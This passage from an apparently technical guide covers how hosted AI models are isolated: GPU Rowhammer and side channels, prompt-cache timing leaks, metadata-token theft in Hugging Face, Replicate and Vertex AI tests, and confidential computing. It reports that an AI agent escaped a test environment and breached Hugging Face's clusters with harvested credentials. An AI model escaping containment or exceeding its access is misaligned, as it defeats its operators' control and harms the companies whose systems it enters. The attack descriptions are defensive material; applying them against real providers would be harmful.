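With passthrough, the risk arises when the provider gives the card to its next tenant. The provider should clear the GPU's memory first, and a tenant with sensitive data should ask for written confirmation that it does. A shared engine reuses memory much more often, giving the blocks from one customer's finished request to the next customer's. Clearing the card between tenants doesn't help there, so customers depend on the engine never reading old data from a reused block.

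### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows lose charge and their bits flip, which lets the program change data it has no permission to touch. The attacker has to run code on the GPU, so a customer who only sends prompts cannot do this directly. A tenant that runs its own GPU programs could, and so could malicious code in a model artifact.

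The first such attack on a GPU, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), produced only eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. One flip was enough to reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the card can repair a single flipped bit. On an A6000, ECC can slow inference by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory.

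GPUBreach went further on the same type of card with ECC off. Lin and colleagues flipped bits in the GPU's page tables to access all of its memory, including other programs' cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They then took control of the host, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU limited the GPU to permitted areas of main memory, but the driver trusted data that the GPU could write there. Corrupting that data made the driver write outside those areas. Google paid the researchers $600, and NVIDIA said it might update its security notice. The researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

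GPUThor, published in August 2026, showed that NVIDIA's main recommendation was no longer sufficient. Lin and colleagues tested the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 with ECC off and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. On an A6000 with ECC on, they caused about one error an hour that the card could detect but not correct. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until the GPU was reset.

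The researchers also took control of the host with ECC on, after four days of preparation and a final stage of less than two minutes. One method used a rare triple bit flip that ECC corrected wrongly, and it worked with the IOMMU on. The other used more common double bit flips but needed the IOMMU off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that the host takeover with ECC on worked on all four cards, but the researchers demonstrated it only on an A6000 with a single tenant. They had rented the other three cards from a provider that did not let them turn on ECC.

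According to a summary by OSG (2026), a research-computing network, NVIDIA now recommends that operators turn on both ECC and IOMMU isolation, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. It also recommends data-centre products for users who need more assurance. GPUThor found no bit flips on the cards it tested that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in NVIDIA's A100 and H100. Many large models run on such GPUs, so the demonstrated danger is mainly to smaller models on workstation cards. This could change, because the A100's ECC is no stronger than that of the workstation cards and a triple flip would defeat it too.

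### Side channels between partitions

A side channel reveals information through an effect such as timing, without giving the attacker access to the data itself. Researchers have found several side channels between tenants that NVIDIA's sharing features are supposed to separate.

Behind Bars examines MIG partitions on an H100. Starting a program on the GPU triggers a memory barrier, which makes earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. The barrier also slows certain reads in other partitions, so an attacker in one of them can detect when the victim's programs start by timing its own reads. Different language models produce different patterns, and so do the prefill and decode phases of a single request. Gu and colleagues could estimate the lengths of the prompt and the answer by measuring how long each phase lasts.

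*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack on MIG on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each area of main memory and moves the busiest areas into GPU memory. All MIG partitions share the counters and the driver that responds to them, so one partition can affect how soon another's data moves.

Jin and colleagues studied virtual machines that take turns using an A10 GPU, a type that Azure and other clouds rent out. The GPU keeps recent address translations in a small cache called a TLB. When one virtual machine's turn ends, traces of its activity remain in the TLB, where the next one can detect them.

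| Study | Hardware and sharing | Measured result | NVIDIA's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | H100 with MIG | Identified the language model and estimated prompt and answer lengths | Acknowledged the report and asked for a three-month delay before publication |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200 with MIG | Estimated the number of tokens processed to within 4.6 on average; sent about 8,500 bits a second between partitions | Not a security issue, because the leakage is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink |
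| Jin and colleagues | A10 with vGPU time-sharing | Identified web pages on another tenant's virtual desktop with up to 91% accuracy | Not a bug; newer GPUs will isolate TLBs better |

Nazaraliyev and colleagues respond that their attack doesn't require the two tenants to share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. NVIDIA is right that the leakage is coarse, at least for language models. These attacks reveal which model is running and how much text it handles, but not the words. A firm that summarises complaints could probably tolerate this, but a law firm might not if a rival could infer from a sudden run of very long prompts that the firm was reviewing documents for a deal.

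The rate of 8,500 bits a second is for a *covert channel*, in which programs in both partitions cooperate to pass data. Even if a model has no egress, malicious code in its artifact could use such a channel to signal to an accomplice who rents another partition of the same GPU, and a firewall would not detect it. At that rate, sending a 40-character access key would take about 0.04 seconds, a 2,000-character complaint about two seconds, and 50 gigabytes of weights about a year and a half. The attacker would first have to get a partition on the right GPU, which may be difficult in a large cloud.

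Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes these channels but not all others. *NVBleed* (2025) found leakage through NVLink between GPUs in the same server, partly because ordinary programs could read its traffic counters. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns a channel between GPUs through the host's memory. A tenant that must rule out both needs the whole server.

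### How an engine shares work between customers

Most sharing between customers of a pay-per-token service happens inside the engine, where neither MIG nor a virtual machine separates them. To produce a token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory. If the engine has 30 requests in a batch, one pass through the weights can produce a token for each, in much less time than 30 separate passes would take. The calculations don't mix one customer's text with another's, but only the engine's own bookkeeping keeps the requests separate, so a flaw in it could expose the whole batch.

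The engine can also keep a request's key-value cache after the answer is complete and reuse it for a later request that begins with the same text. In the models behind nearly all chat services, the stored values for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The values for the shared beginning are therefore the same in both requests, so the engine can skip that part of the prefill phase without changing the answer. Providers pass on some of the savings. OpenAI and Google, for example, have offered a 90% discount on cached input tokens for some models.

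Reusing cached computation for the beginning of a prompt makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner. If customers share the cache, someone can send a guess at the beginning of another customer's prompt and judge from the response time whether anyone has recently sent it.

### Audits of prompt-cache sharing

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. For each test of sharing between customers, they used two accounts:

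1. The "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, once or several times.
2. The "attacker" account sent a prompt with the same first 95% but a different ending, and measured the time to the first token.
3. The attacker also timed new random prompts, which could not be in the cache.
4. After 250 measurements of each kind, the researchers compared the two sets of times. They counted a difference only if the probability of getting it by chance was below one in a hundred million.

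The researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between all customers for at least one model: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this was an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search. For their chat models, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as their documentation stated. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

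The audit could miss caches that had little effect on response times. For example, DeepSeek reported cached tokens in its responses, but its timings showed no clear difference. The token counts confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

Giving each API account a separate cache does not always keep users' caches apart. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) ran similar tests on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept direct customers' caches separate. But when Fahey went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, all three shared caches between different OpenRouter users. OpenRouter sent everyone's requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated OpenRouter's users as one customer. Groq reported cached tokens in every test between users, and OpenAI in 4.8% of them. Fireworks didn't report cached tokens in these tests, but its response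 times clearly indicated sharing.

The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys through OpenRouter. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked for access to the code, but Fahey sent an invitation and got no response. Any company that serves several customers through a single API key could have the same problem.

Sources disagree on how much an attacker could learn. Fahey, citing the 2025 audit for the method, writes that an attacker can recover a prompt token by token, but Gu and colleagues tried this and failed because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Each guess also entered the cache, which spoiled repeated measurements. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, cites recent studies in which malicious tenants could reconstruct private prompts from shared caches. The most realistic near-term danger is to prompts with a known template, where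 the attacker has to guess only a name or an account number.

The remedy is to let a request reuse cached work only from the same customer. Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user and expect it to keep most of the speed benefit, since different users' prompts rarely begin with the same long text. Fahey proposes that gateways forward an identifier for each of their users and providers keep a separate cache for each identifier. The service should take this identifier from the caller's verified credentials, because an attacker could forge one in the request itself. A provider could also delay cached responses to take as long as uncached ones, which would still save computing but give customers no speed benefit.

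### Configuration checklist

For an engine that serves one tenant:

- Assign whole GPUs to the tenant's virtual machine, and run the driver and container toolkit inside it.
- Confirm that the host's IOMMU is on and restricts the GPU to that guest's memory.
- Turn on ECC if the card supports it, and check the setting on every new machine. Avoid cards on which the provider does not allow it.
- Use toolkit version 1.19.1 or later, and start containers only from images that the team has built or reviewed.
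- Set alerts for memory errors, row remapping (the card's replacement of faulty memory rows) and unexpected GPU resets.
- Get the provider's written confirmation that it clears GPU memory before giving the card to someone else.
- Rent every GPU in the server if leakage through NVLink or the host's memory would be unacceptable.
- Separate prompt caches within the organisation if some users handle data that others must not learn about.

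For a service with many tenants, the operator should apply the same settings for the IOMMU, ECC, toolkit and alerts, and also:

- Decide which tenants may share an engine. Give any tenant that cannot accept a shared process its own engine, virtual machine and GPU.
- Run tenants' own code, including custom model-loading code, only on GPUs that no other tenant uses.
- Use MIG only for tenants that accept leakage about their model and its activity, and put each partition in a separate virtual machine where the hardware allows it. If it allows only containers, do not share the GPU between tenants that distrust each other.
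- Block tenants' access to GPU profilers and performance counters.
- Keep a separate prompt cache for each customer, identified by verified credentials. If a gateway cannot pass that identity to the provider, use separate provider accounts or turn caching off.
- Tell customers whether they share an engine and at what level the service shares prompt caches.

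## Limiting the workload's credentials and network reach

In most published attacks on model-hosting services, code in the model's container reached other systems through an access token, a stored password or an open network connection that it should not have had. These attacks did not break a hypervisor. A tenant with its own virtual machine and GPU is therefore still poorly isolated if that machine holds credentials that work elsewhere.

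### The 2024 tests of Hugging Face and Replicate

In 2024, Wiz tested whether a malicious model could get out of Hugging Face's hosting service. The researchers copied the language model GPT-2, changed its pickle file to run their code on loading, and uploaded it as a private model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files but ran models even if the scan marked them as dangerous, because many users still depended on the format. When the researchers sent the model a request, their code ran.

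The model ran in a *pod*, the unit in which Kubernetes groups one or more containers, on a cluster hosted at AWS. From the pod, the researchers reached the metadata service of the *node*, the machine running the pod, and obtained the node's AWS identity. They exchanged this for a Kubernetes credential with the node's privileges, then listed every pod in the cluster and read secrets (stored passwords and keys). Wiz says that the secrets allowed lateral movement within the cluster and could have given access to other customers' private models.

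The researchers used an insecure default that Wiz had already seen many times in AWS's Kubernetes service. The pod was not properly separated from the node, so a stranger's model could take on the identity of the machine that ran it. Wiz's summary of the work mentions "container escape techniques", but none of the steps it describes exploited a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor.

Wiz found another gap in Spaces, where Hugging Face's users host small AI applications. The environment that built applications was less restricted than the one that ran them. During a build, the researchers' code could reach an internal registry that held container images for many customers, and could download or overwrite any of them. An attacker could have overwritten images to insert hostile code into other people's applications. Wiz recommended that even internal registries authenticate their users. Hugging Face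 worked with Wiz to fix both problems and adopted Wiz's scanning products.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a similar test of Replicate, a platform where customers run their own and other people's models. The researchers uploaded a container image with malicious code and gained full control of their own container. Replicate had avoided Hugging Face's mistake. The pod had no special privileges on the node and no Kubernetes credentials, so the researchers could not issue commands to the cluster or easily escape the pod.

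The researchers' container shared a network with another container in the same pod, which had an open, unencrypted connection to a server running Redis, an in-memory database. The server required a password, which the researchers couldn't find. But their container had network-administration privileges, so they could insert commands into the other container's connection, which was already logged in. The Redis server checked identity only when the connection opened and accepted everything that arrived on it afterwards.

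The server held a queue of requests from many Replicate customers. Each request contained the prompt, the name of the model, some details about the user and an address to notify about the result. The researchers demonstrated the danger without touching anyone else's data by altering a request from a second account of their own. The researchers' own server received the prompt and the answer, and could change the answer. An attacker could have done this to any Replicate customer. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. Replicate fixed it promptly, and Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

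### The 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Two years later, a real intrusion at Hugging Face spread in much the same way. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on a worker, a machine that processes uploaded data. The attacker gained control of the node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and then moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face doesn't explain how the attacker got from the worker to the node, so the attack may have included a container escape.

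The attacker was an AI agent that ran on OpenAI's models and had escaped from a test environment, as Stokel-Walker reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events from its activity. A human intruder might overlook a credential in an obscure file or run out of time to try it, but an operator shouldn't count on either with an agent that works at this pace.

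The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It closed the two code-execution paths in its data processing, rebuilt the affected nodes, replaced the credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters would run. When it published the disclosure, it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data.

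### ModeLeak and the service agents of Vertex AI

On Google's Vertex AI, the recurring weakness has been the identity that customers' code runs under. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, describes two flaws.

One flaw was in custom jobs, code that customers run to train or tune a model. A user with permission only to create such a job could run code under a service agent with much wider permissions. Unit 42's code took the service agent's credentials from the metadata service. With them, it could read, change and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project and access all of its BigQuery tables.

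The other flaw let a deployed model steal its neighbours. Unit 42 put a malicious model on an endpoint in its own test project. The model ran in a Google-managed tenant project, under an account that could only read. Reading turned out to be enough:

1. The account could list the Kubernetes clusters in the tenant project and fetch credentials for them.
2. In the clusters, it could see which other models the customer had deployed, and download their container images.
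3. It could copy the storage buckets that held the deployed models, including the adapters from the customer's own tuning of large language models, which Google's console did not let even the owner export.

A company that deployed one bad model from a public repository could therefore have lost every other model in the same project. The test covered one customer's models and didn't show access to another customer's. Google fixed both flaws.

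In March 2026, Unit 42 published a finding about Agent Engine, Google's service for running AI agents. As Unit 42's *Double Agents* explains, agents ran by default under a service agent that Google managed. Unit 42 deployed an agent with a tool that asked the metadata service for this identity's token and returned it in the agent's reply. The token gave access to:

- all data in every storage bucket in the customer's project, to read but not to change
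- container images in private Google repositories, including the code behind Agent Engine, and the names of many other restricted images
- deployment files in the tenant project, which named internal Google projects and buckets

Some of Google's other controls did limit access. Unit 42 tried to open one of the internal buckets but couldn't. The token's scopes, which limit the Google services it can be used with, covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow them. But the service agent had no permission to use those services by default, so the scopes alone gave no access to anyone's email.

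In reply, Google said that customers can replace the default service agent with their own service account, which has only the permissions the agent needs. It also confirmed that its controls prevent the service agent from altering production images, so an attacker could study Google's code for further flaws but could not use this access to plant hostile code in the images that other customers run. Google has rewritten its documentation to explain which identities Vertex AI uses, and has changed the deployment process since Unit 42's test.

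The advice about service accounts is sound, but it helps only customers who act on it. Google already had reason to change the default. In *Double Agent*, published in January, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber had described two more routes to service-agent credentials. They found that someone with permission to update an existing agent could insert code into it, take the service agent's token and use it to read chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and storage buckets.

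Shparaga and Hasson also found a route through Ray on Vertex AI, a feature for spreading AI work across several machines. A user with the read-only "Viewer" role could open a command line on the cluster's main machine with full administrator rights. From there, the user could get a token from the metadata service for the Custom Code Service Agent, with read and write access to storage and BigQuery. Unit 42 had taken over the same service agent through custom jobs in 2024. Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team.

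The Vertex AI upload flaw, another from 2026, also ended with a stolen metadata-service token. Google closed individual attack routes after ModeLeak but left identities with broad permissions attached to machines that run customers' code, and researchers kept finding new ways to reach those identities.

### Cutting the model off from the metadata service

The safest arrangement is a virtual machine with no cloud identity attached, because the metadata service then has no identity to issue a token for. This is practical for many models, since an inference engine doesn't need access to other cloud services once it has its weights. The team's release process can copy the approved files onto a disk and attach it to the machine as read-only. Without an attached identity, none of the Vertex AI attacks would have produced a token. On a managed service, though, only the provider can remove the identity.

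If the machine needs an identity for other software, such as the program that manages its containers, the operator has to keep the model away from the metadata service. For Hugging Face's cluster, Wiz recommended the second version of AWS's metadata service with a *hop limit*, which sets how many network steps a reply can travel. A limit of one lets the reply reach the node, which is one step away, but not a pod on its own network, which is two steps away. This would have stopped Wiz's researchers from taking the node's identity and using it on the cluster. A pod that uses the node's network directly would still get the reply, so the operator shouldn't run models with that setting.

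The block has to apply to every request, however a program makes it. Tenable's *Microsoft Azure AI/ML Studio Information Disclosure* describes a failure from October 2024. Microsoft's command-line tool redirected requests for the metadata service, but a direct request from the same machine went through and returned tokens for a subscription that belonged to Microsoft, not the customer. Tenable, a security company, rated the problem as low severity and had no reason to think it exposed other customers. Microsoft said it was looking into further protections. An operator who tests the block should send a plain web request from inside the model's container, because hostile code need not use the official tool.

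This control would not have helped Replicate, where the researchers never used a metadata service.

### Giving each deployment a narrow identity

If a model needs an identity, the operator should create one for that deployment alone and let it read only the files it uses. In Unit 42's March 2026 test, a service account limited to one bucket would have given the attacker access to that bucket instead of every bucket in the project. It would also have prevented the attacker from using the token to access Google's private repositories, unless someone had granted the account access to them.

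The malicious model in ModeLeak could copy the others because all the models ran under one account that could read every model. Giving each model its own identity would have stopped this. Customers could not make that change inside Google's tenant project, but they could have limited the loss by deploying untested models in a separate project. Unit 42 recommends keeping development and production apart for this reason, and allowing very few people to deploy models where sensitive ones run.

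Google now offers a narrower identity for agents. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a separate identity for each agent, tied to its lifecycle. According to Google Cloud, agents don't share an identity by default, other accounts can't impersonate it, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. A customer can also set a *principal access boundary*, which caps the resources an agent can reach even if someone later grants it too much access.

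Agent identity is a good answer to Unit 42's finding, but only for agents that have it, and the customer has to select it when creating the agent. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommends it but still lists the Google-managed service agent as the default for agents that use service accounts. A security team can check an existing agent's identity in its `effectiveIdentity` field.

### Short-lived and bound tokens

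A token's lifetime limits how long a thief can use it after losing access to the machine. The Azure tokens that Tenable obtained were valid for almost 24 hours, which is long for a machine that runs customers' code, and an hour would be better. But a shorter lifetime would not by itself have stopped any of the attacks above, because code still running on the machine can request a new token. An attacker could also finish before a one-hour token expires. At an assumed one gigabit per second, copying 50 gigabytes of weights would take less than seven minutes.

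Short credential lifetimes are more useful after an attack. Hugging Face had to revoke and replace the credentials affected by the 2026 breach, then began a wider replacement as a precaution. Tokens that expire within the hour would leave fewer credentials to revoke and replace.

Binding a token to one machine gives stronger protection. Google ties the tokens of agent identities to a certificate in the agent's runtime environment, so a request from anywhere else fails with a 401 error. This would have made the token in Unit 42's agent reply useless to whoever received it. Hostile code could still use the token from inside the agent's environment, so a bound token needs narrow permissions too. Customers can turn the binding off if their agents must share tokens, though Google strongly discourages this.

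### Removing cluster credentials

Kubernetes normally gives each pod a credential for the cluster's control plane. A model that only answers prompts doesn't need it, and the operator can turn it off. Replicate's pods had no such credential, which is one reason Wiz's researchers had to attack through the network.

At Hugging Face, the researchers got their cluster access from the node's cloud identity, so turning off the pod's own credential would not have been enough. In ModeLeak, Google had linked accounts in its cloud to accounts in Kubernetes, so an account for reading cloud resources also gave access to the clusters. An operator therefore has to check what each cloud identity can do inside the cluster, as well as which credentials the pod holds. Removing Google's link for the model's account would have kept Unit 42's code from listing the other deployments through Kubernetes, but the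 code could still have copied the storage buckets, which it reached directly.

The cluster also needs to keep each customer's secrets separate. If it stores one customer's passwords where another customer's pod can read them, a single stolen credential exposes both customers.

### Private endpoints and internal connections

A private endpoint stops outsiders from sending requests to a model, even if they have a valid key. Customers can restrict access to the storage behind the model in the same way. If a bucket accepts requests only from the customer's private network, an attacker can't use a stolen token to access it from their own computer. This restriction would have hindered Unit 42's use of the service-agent token, as long as it covered Google's service agents as well as ordinary accounts.

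Private addresses are much less useful against code already inside the network. Replicate's Redis server was on an internal network, and the attack came from within it. Firewall rules between pods would not have helped either, because Kubernetes applies its network policies to whole pods, and the malicious container shared a pod with the neighbouring container whose connection it used.

To guard against a breach like Replicate's, an operator should put each customer's code in its own pod, without network-administration privileges, and encrypt the connections between internal services. Encryption would have prevented the researchers from reading the neighbour's traffic or adding to it unnoticed. A separate queue for each customer would have limited the damage if they had got in anyway.

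### Denying egress by default

With egress denied by default, a workload can open connections only to destinations the operator has approved. The rule should cover the provider's internal addresses as well as the internet, since most of these attacks targeted internal systems.

A default-deny egress rule would have disrupted the Hugging Face test and ModeLeak by blocking the outbound connection through which the researchers controlled their code. But Wiz also built a version of its model that didn't need such a connection. When a prompt contained a certain keyword, the model ran a command and returned the result as its answer. Unit 42's agent also delivered its stolen token in a normal reply. Egress rules don't stop data from leaving in answers, so they work best on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing except the current request.

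Egress rules are also too coarse for some problems. A build in Hugging Face Spaces had to send its finished image to the registry, so the operator couldn't block the registry's address. Only the registry could check whose image the build was about to overwrite.

The filter can fail, too. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), a report for the news site The Record, describes a flaw that the security start-up AIR found in Vercel Sandbox. Vercel lets customers restrict a sandbox to a list of approved servers. AIR showed that code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate, which caused that server to contact one that the attacker controlled. That request carried the secret data. The filter didn't block it because the sandbox never connected directly to the attacker's server.

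AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack. When Smalley's report appeared on 13 October 2026, Vercel had no patch, and AIR's co-founder said the company was still unsure how to make one. Smalley also quotes Nic Adams, the head of another security company, who said an approved server could become an "unwitting courier for stolen credentials". Any outside server on the list could relay credentials this way, including one owned by a trusted company.

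For a model that only answers prompts, the operator can avoid the problem by leaving the list of outside servers empty. Agents' tools usually need to reach other services, so their operators should send that traffic through a gateway that they control and log. They should also keep valuable credentials in the gateway so that the agents never have them.

The firm with the complaint records already runs its virtual machine without a route to the internet. It can also give the machine no cloud identity and keep the model's weights on a read-only disk. Hostile code in the model could still try to hide data in the summaries, but it couldn't steal a cloud token or contact an outside server.

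### Flaws in the provider's control plane

A customer can set these limits correctly and still be exposed, because the provider's systems control who may create, change or read each resource. An attacker who finds a flaw in those checks could exploit it without running code in a model or breaking out of an isolated environment.

Between April and July 2026, Microsoft disclosed three serious flaws in its AI hosting services. *CVE-2026-32213 (GCVE-0-2026-32213)* (2026), from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces Microsoft's record of an authorisation flaw in Azure AI Foundry. Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) covers agents that customers had published from Foundry to Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-45499 Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* concerns *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets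 a provider's server to send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, which may include internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach.

| Flaw | Service | What failed | Access the attacker needed | Microsoft's severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32213 (April) | Azure AI Foundry | Authorisation | None | 10.0 |
| CVE-2026-35435 (May) | Foundry agents published to Microsoft 365 | Access control | None | 8.6 |
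| CVE-2026-45499 (July) | Azure OpenAI | Server-side request forgery | An account with low privileges | 9.9 |

The US vulnerability database gave the April flaw 9.8 out of 10 because its analysts did not share Microsoft's view that the damage could extend beyond the vulnerable component. The May flaw scored lower because it could expose data but not alter it or interrupt the service.

Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the May and July flaws, that customers don't need to do anything, and that nobody had exploited either flaw. The April record lists an official fix and no known exploitation. Customers could not have patched any of these flaws themselves, because the faulty software ran only on Microsoft's side. Microsoft describes each flaw in about a sentence, without stating whose data was within reach or how long the flaw had existed, so a customer can't tell from the description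 whether its own prompts or models were at risk. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, also lists an earlier flaw of the same kind as July's, a server-side request forgery in Azure OpenAI with a 2025 identifier.

### CosmosEscape

Wiz has published far more detail about a flaw in Azure Cosmos DB, a database service on which many other Microsoft services depend. Cosmos DB is not an AI service, but the case shows how one shared component can undo the separation between tenants. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* (2026) describes how it unfolded:

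1. The researchers sent specially written queries to their own database. Cosmos DB turned queries of this type into program code and restricted what that code could do, but the restrictions had gaps. The researchers could run any code they liked on the *gateway*, a shared service that executes many customers' queries.
2. The gateway held credentials that led to a signing key. It used this key to look up the password, or primary key, of whichever account a query was for.
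3. The signing key was not limited to one account. It could retrieve the primary key of any Cosmos DB account, in any region, with full rights to read and change the data.
4. The same key opened a directory of all accounts in each region, so an attacker could have looked up a particular company and gone straight to its databases.

The researchers had to bypass a query restriction, but they didn't need to break a virtual machine. Private endpoints gave no protection, because the gateway also enforced them. Microsoft's own services were also exposed. Wiz names Teams, Copilot and the identity service Entra ID among those that store data in Cosmos DB.

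Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours but took until July 2026 to replace the design. Microsoft removed the platform-wide key, strengthened authentication between its services and added monitoring. It reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests.

### What these flaws imply for a claim to zero trust

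Microsoft's zero trust claim concerns containing customers' workloads, and the 2026 flaws don't contradict its argument that a virtual machine can contain a model. But the Cosmos DB gateway ran customers' queries while it had access to a key for every account. Microsoft restricted the queries but trusted the gateway completely, so the failure of one restriction exposed the whole service.

The NIST standard is stricter because it limits each grant of access to what the task needs. To answer a query, the gateway needed only one account's key, and only while that query ran. Cosmos DB did not meet this standard before the redesign, however strong Azure's hypervisor was. Wiz similarly argues that a provider should put a strong boundary tightly around anything a tenant can run, treat everything inside as hostile, and keep privileged credentials out.

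The Foundry authorisation flaw is a different problem, because zero trust depends on each access decision being right. If a check wrongly approves an attacker, later layers will treat the request as legitimate. A provider can reduce this risk by having a second system check each request independently. In Unit 42's test of Agent Engine, for example, the token's scopes would have allowed access to Gmail, but the separate permission check did not.

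It is fairer to compare providers by how much a single failure could expose than by how many flaws have been published. Microsoft issues public records for flaws that it has already fixed and that customers can't patch, and a provider that kept quiet about such flaws would look safer than it was. To judge the exposure, a buyer can ask whether any component that runs customers' code or queries can obtain credentials for more than one customer, and whether that same component enforces the private endpoints.

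Customers can reduce the data that a provider's internal keys can reach, even though they can't restrict the keys' permissions. A firm can turn off saved message history, delete uploaded files once the model has used them, and keep its main database outside the AI service. It would then lose less if the provider's checks failed.

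## Keeping the provider's staff and the model maker out

An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the guest but not the reverse, because the hypervisor manages the guest's memory and can read all of it. An administrator who controls the host can therefore copy a running model's memory without logging in to the virtual machine. Credential and network limits inside the guest would not prevent this.

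*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that someone with access to the server's memory while a language model runs could read the prompt, the answer so far, the key-value cache and the weights. Customers want to keep their prompts and answers private, and model makers want to protect their weights. A brief look at memory can expose a prompt. Stealing the weights means copying tens or hundreds of gigabytes, but they stay valuable for as long as people use the model.

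A provider can remove its own staff's means of access, but customers mostly have to trust that it has done so. It can also use confidential computing, which gives customers some evidence they can check themselves.

### Zero operator access in Amazon's Mantle

In December 2025 AWS described Mantle, a new inference engine for Bedrock. AWS already limited each operator to the systems a task required, for as long as the task took, and logged any access to customer data. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, the engine "eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data".

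AWS installs no login tools on Mantle's machines, not even a serial console, so its staff manage them through automation and restricted APIs. Mantle accepts only inference software updates that have a valid signature. The machines run a fixed software image, and a security component called NitroTPM signs measurements of the software loaded at startup. Customers' prompts stay encrypted on the way to Mantle.

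AWS makes a similar promise about the layer below. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) states that nobody can log in to a Nitro host or access the memory of an EC2 virtual machine, and that AWS's service terms include these restrictions. NCC Group reviewed the Nitro design in 2023 and supported AWS's claims, but that was before Mantle existed.

This protects well against a curious or bribed administrator, and against an intruder with a stolen staff password. It is weaker against AWS as a company, because AWS controls which updates Mantle accepts and could approve a version that records prompts. In its description of Mantle, AWS doesn't mention a way for Bedrock customers to check the signed measurements themselves. Customers who want to do their own checking can run the model on EC2, where AWS offers NitroTPM attestation.

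### Bedrock's exceptions for abuse detection

AWS documents exceptions to its promise about its operators in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and *Data retention*, which describe what AWS stores and who may read it.

| Traffic on Bedrock | What AWS keeps | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Models that permit zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI models, except the open-weight gpt-oss family | Traffic that an automatic filter flags, for up to 30 days | Automated checks only |
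| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS reviewers |
| Images that look like child sexual abuse material | The flagged input or output | AWS reviewers, who may report it to the authorities |

The abuse-detection page says that people review only flagged traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1, but the retention page says that AWS may review any request. A customer should plan for human review of any Fable request.

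Customers eligible for AWS's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme get zero retention on the Fable models until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days too, though it plans to let them use their own encryption keys and storage.

An administrator can enforce zero retention across an organisation with an AWS policy, which makes models that require retention unavailable. Setting `store=false` on a single request doesn't guarantee zero retention, because AWS may still keep the data for safety review. The retention setting applies to one region at a time. InfoQ reported that Mantle logs its events under a different source name from the rest of Bedrock, so security teams should check that their existing alerts would catch a change to the setting.

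### How confidential computing works

For a hosted model, confidential computing has four steps:

1. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host never receives. Data is readable only inside the processor. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Both also restrict changes to the guest's memory. AMD's processors keep a table of which guest owns each page of memory, and Intel uses trusted firmware to control the guest's page tables.
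2. The GPU starts in a confidential mode that keeps the host out of its working data. The processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange, as do GPUs that work together. NVIDIA's profiling tools turn off their detailed tracing in this mode, since it could leak protected data.
3. The hardware produces an attestation. The processor measures the software that the guest starts with and signs a report, using a key that leads back to AMD or Intel. The GPU produces its own report, which leads back to NVIDIA.
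4. A key service checks the reports and releases secrets only to an approved image. A model maker can deliver encrypted weights and have the service withhold the decryption key from any machine with the wrong measurement.

These steps keep out the host, but anyone who can log in to the guest can still read everything. If the customer and the model maker want to hide their data from each other, neither can have a login. Both need to approve the same image and make sure it can't send either one's data to the other.

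### One attested request

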